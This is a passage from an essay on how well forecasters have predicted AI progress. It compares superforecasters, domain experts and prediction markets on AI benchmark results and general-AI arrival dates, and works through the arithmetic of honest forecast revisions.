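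The tournament's average log score was 0.701, on a scale where a flat forecast scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about dates and quantities. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto also found that forecasts looking roughly two years ahead scored no worse than those looking less than a year ahead, though nobody yet knows whether that holds for ten years.

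### Four surprises in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows the direction of error more clearly, because its superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

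| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Progress in language models drove all four achievements, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and even a careful forecaster can be greatly surprised once. If the achievements had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts', and either figure would be strong evidence against the forecasters.

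These forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they were not slow to expect change in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual but didn't beat the trend formula.

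The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about threats to humanity by 2100, so short-run accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

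### The same error in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

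The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems. A commenter pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so the experts had forecast about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A record score on so few problems is partly luck, but the experts had expected AI to take five years to reach it.

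In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system's horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

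Carelessness explains these errors better than dishonesty does. The institute published the tournament's benchmark results in September 2025, and two months later its panel underestimated a benchmark again. Someone who has been too low several times in a row should raise the next forecast, unless she has a reason to think progress is about to slow. Dishonesty fits poorly because superforecasters have no AI products to sell, the tournament rewarded accuracy, and they were further from the truth than the experts.

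The error may be specific to benchmarks, though. AI companies work hard to raise these scores, and Prieto's other measures of progress were lower than forecast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older survey of AI experts' estimated dates for 32 milestones and concluded that their timing was "just right", though it acknowledged that the grading was subjective. The tendency to underestimate benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that the forecasts for general AI are too late.

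### How the arrival dates have moved

Neither of Metaculus's arrival questions has resolved, so nobody can score those forecasts. Their history is still informative if each number is dated correctly. One saved Metaculus page, filed under October 2025, shows a general AI median of 29 November 2031 from 1,421 forecasters. A page from about February 2025 shows 1,499 forecasters. The count has only grown since, so the first page must be older. The same check dates two other Metaculus pages, filed under February and September 2025, to before 21 December 2024. With the wrong dates, forecasters would seem to have changed their minds several times when they hadn't.

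| Date | Median for general AI | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 |
| Before 21 December 2024 | 31 July 2032 | 21 October 2027 |
| 21 December 2024 | – | 11 December 2026 |
| About February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | – |
| 18 July 2025 | – | 2 May 2027 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | – | 19 April 2027 |
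| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 23 June 2028 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 23 August 2028 |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 3 September 2027 |

The first two rows are less certain than the rest because they come from one user's readings of the history. Hadshar recorded the medians for October 2022, and Longterm Wiki, a site that keeps copies of pages about AI, recorded the one for March 2026. The table probably omits the latest date the crowd ever gave. In 2022 a team in the persuasion tournament noted that the general AI date had dropped by 15 years in recent months to 2042, which implies an earlier median of about 2057.

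### Which movements are suspicious

An honest probability for a fixed event should not move predictably. If Nadia expects new evidence to raise her probability from 30% to 40%, on average, by next month, she already has reason to report 40%. This rule does not apply to the median dates in the table, and an honest crowd's median can drift later year after year.

Suppose Nadia thinks general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived before. At the start of 2027, her median arrival date is August 2033, 6.6 years away, because 0.9 raised to the power 6.6 is about one half. If 2027 passes without general AI, her median is still 6.6 years away, in August 2034. The date moves a year later with each year that passes, although she has learned only that general AI hasn't arrived yet. People joke about forecasts that always put general AI the same number of years away,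 but such forecasts may be consistent.

Her probability for a fixed deadline follows the stricter rule. At the start of 2027 she gives arrival before 2031 a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. A year later it will have fallen to 27.1% if AI hasn't arrived, and risen to 100% if it has. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.9 × 27.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 34.4%.

So even this probability should usually drift down while everyone waits. The rare jump to 100% balances the drift.

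Suppose a forecast of any shape gave probability F to AI arriving in a period that has since passed without an arrival. If the forecasters have learned nothing else, their new median is the date by which the old forecast put the total probability of arrival at (1 + F)/2. In about February 2025, Metaculus showed a general AI median of 4 April 2030 and a lower quartile of 10 October 2026. The lower quartile date has now passed, so F is about 25%, and the new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival. That date is April 2034 if the probability between the old median and upper quartile was evenly spread, or early 2032 if it was as concentrated as the probability between the lower quartile and the median.

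The crowd's median forecast on 26 October 2026 was 8 November 2030, seven months later than in February 2025. If the forecast had changed only because time had passed without advanced AI arriving, the median would have been one to three years later still, so the crowd had become less sceptical of an early arrival.

The same calculation separates the effect of waiting from that of news over shorter periods. Between about February and 30 October 2025, the median moved 38 months later, to the June 2033 date shown on Metaculus. Waiting explains between 9 and 20 of those months, so discouraging news or a change in who was forecasting must explain the rest. Between July and October 2026, the median moved almost two years earlier, from October 2032 to 8 November 2030. Waiting cannot move a median earlier. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September may have caused this shift, but the medians alone don't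 identify the cause.

### Testing a fixed deadline

The published quartiles also give a rough probability that general AI will arrive before 4 April 2030. If probability is spread evenly between quartiles, this was 50% in about February 2025, 38% that August and 33% in October. It was 32% in June 2026, according to Metaculus's figures, and had risen to 44% by October.

Honest revisions have a further property that anyone can check. Let p be today's probability and p′ a later one. Since the average of p′ has to equal p,

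average of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′).

The squared revisions should therefore add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. A forecaster whose squared revisions total more than that across many questions is overreacting to news, and one whose total is lower is probably reacting too little. Here the squared revisions total about 0.03, while uncertainty fell by only about 0.003, from 0.250 to 0.247.

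The crowd's forecast thus moved about ten times as much as its uncertainty fell. This would be strong evidence of overreaction across fifty independent questions, but it is weak evidence on a single question, because an honest forecaster can get bad news and then good news and end up near where she began. The rule holds only on average, and this event is still unresolved.

The rule is also hard to test on a crowd, because it applies to one person's beliefs, while the Community Prediction is a median over people who join, leave and forget to update. If attentive users respond to news first and others respond months later, the median will keep moving in the same direction, and a trader could predict its next move even though each user reports honestly whenever she updates. The long fall from about 2057 to 2030 could be an example, or it could equally be a series of separate surprises, such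 as ChatGPT and the models that followed it. A handful of saved medians is not enough to tell which.

Asking the same people twice avoids part of this problem. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single upward revision isn't a sign of carelessness, but the case for a predictable error will be stronger if the averages keep rising in later surveys.

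### An unchanged number on Manifold

Traders on Manifold's copy of the general AI question seem to disagree with Metaculus's crowd. Manifold's page showed an expected date of 2036.04 on both 7 April and 15 December 2025, while Metaculus's median moved from April 2030 to June 2033. The apparent gap between the sites therefore shrank from nearly six years to under three, entirely because Metaculus's median changed.

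The market had 23 traders. An automated market maker's price stays where the last trader left it, so a price that hasn't changed in eight months may only mean that traders weren't paying attention. Thin trading can make two crowds appear to disagree or converge when only one has revised its forecast.

The other difficulty is that Manifold's figure, which was 2036.38 by April 2026, is a mean and Metaculus's is a median. To estimate a Metaculus mean, we can spread the probability evenly within each of the first three quarters of its June 2026 distribution. That mean is later than Manifold's if the dates in the last quarter, which starts in June 2041, average later than about 2049. They probably do, since that quarter extends beyond 2199. So the Manifold traders, who look more sceptical, may have been expecting general AI slightly sooner.

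Probabilities for a fixed deadline are easier to compare. In March 2025 a Manifold market with 268 traders gave weakly general AI a 29% chance of arriving by the end of that year. The Metaculus quartiles from 21 December 2024 imply about 31%. The two sites had different resolution rules and the figures are three months apart, so the near match may be partly luck, but there is no sign of a real disagreement. A deadline that near also avoids most of the bias towards 50% that Page and Clemen found in markets far from their deadline.

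### Scored forecasters against market prices

A fair contest between scoring and trading needs the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench, which *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced, comes close. It asks people and AI systems to forecast questions taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a fourth platform called Infer, then compares them with each platform's own number. (Metaculus's number is a crowd forecast, so the "market" in these results is a mixture.)

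*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses the results up to August 2026. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters each made a single set of forecasts, and 57 of the market questions have since resolved. The median superforecaster forecast had a Brier loss of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the platforms' prices on the same day. The difference is 0.0173 (95% confidence interval 0.0016 to 0.0354).

This is modest evidence in favour of the scored forecasters. The interval almost reaches zero, the author is a pseudonymous forum user, and the forecasters had seen each question's price from ten days earlier. One forecaster wrote that the market's 36% looked about right. The result therefore shows that skilled people could improve on a market price they had seen, but not that they could forecast well without one.

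The AI entrants' results show how much seeing the market price can make a forecaster look more skilled. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own AI models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

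Markets did better in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), which compared Kalshi and Polymarket with statistical models based on opinion polls. Every market forecast of the national presidential race was more accurate than every model. Kalshi also beat every model in the state and Senate races. But on control of the House of Representatives, a bettor who trusted the website FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts would have made 32 cents for each dollar bet against Kalshi's prices.

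Kalshi's markets on individual House districts were also an exception. They ran for only six days, attracted little trading, and had less accurate prices. Manifold's copy of the general AI question, with 23 traders, is more like those markets than like the presidential ones.
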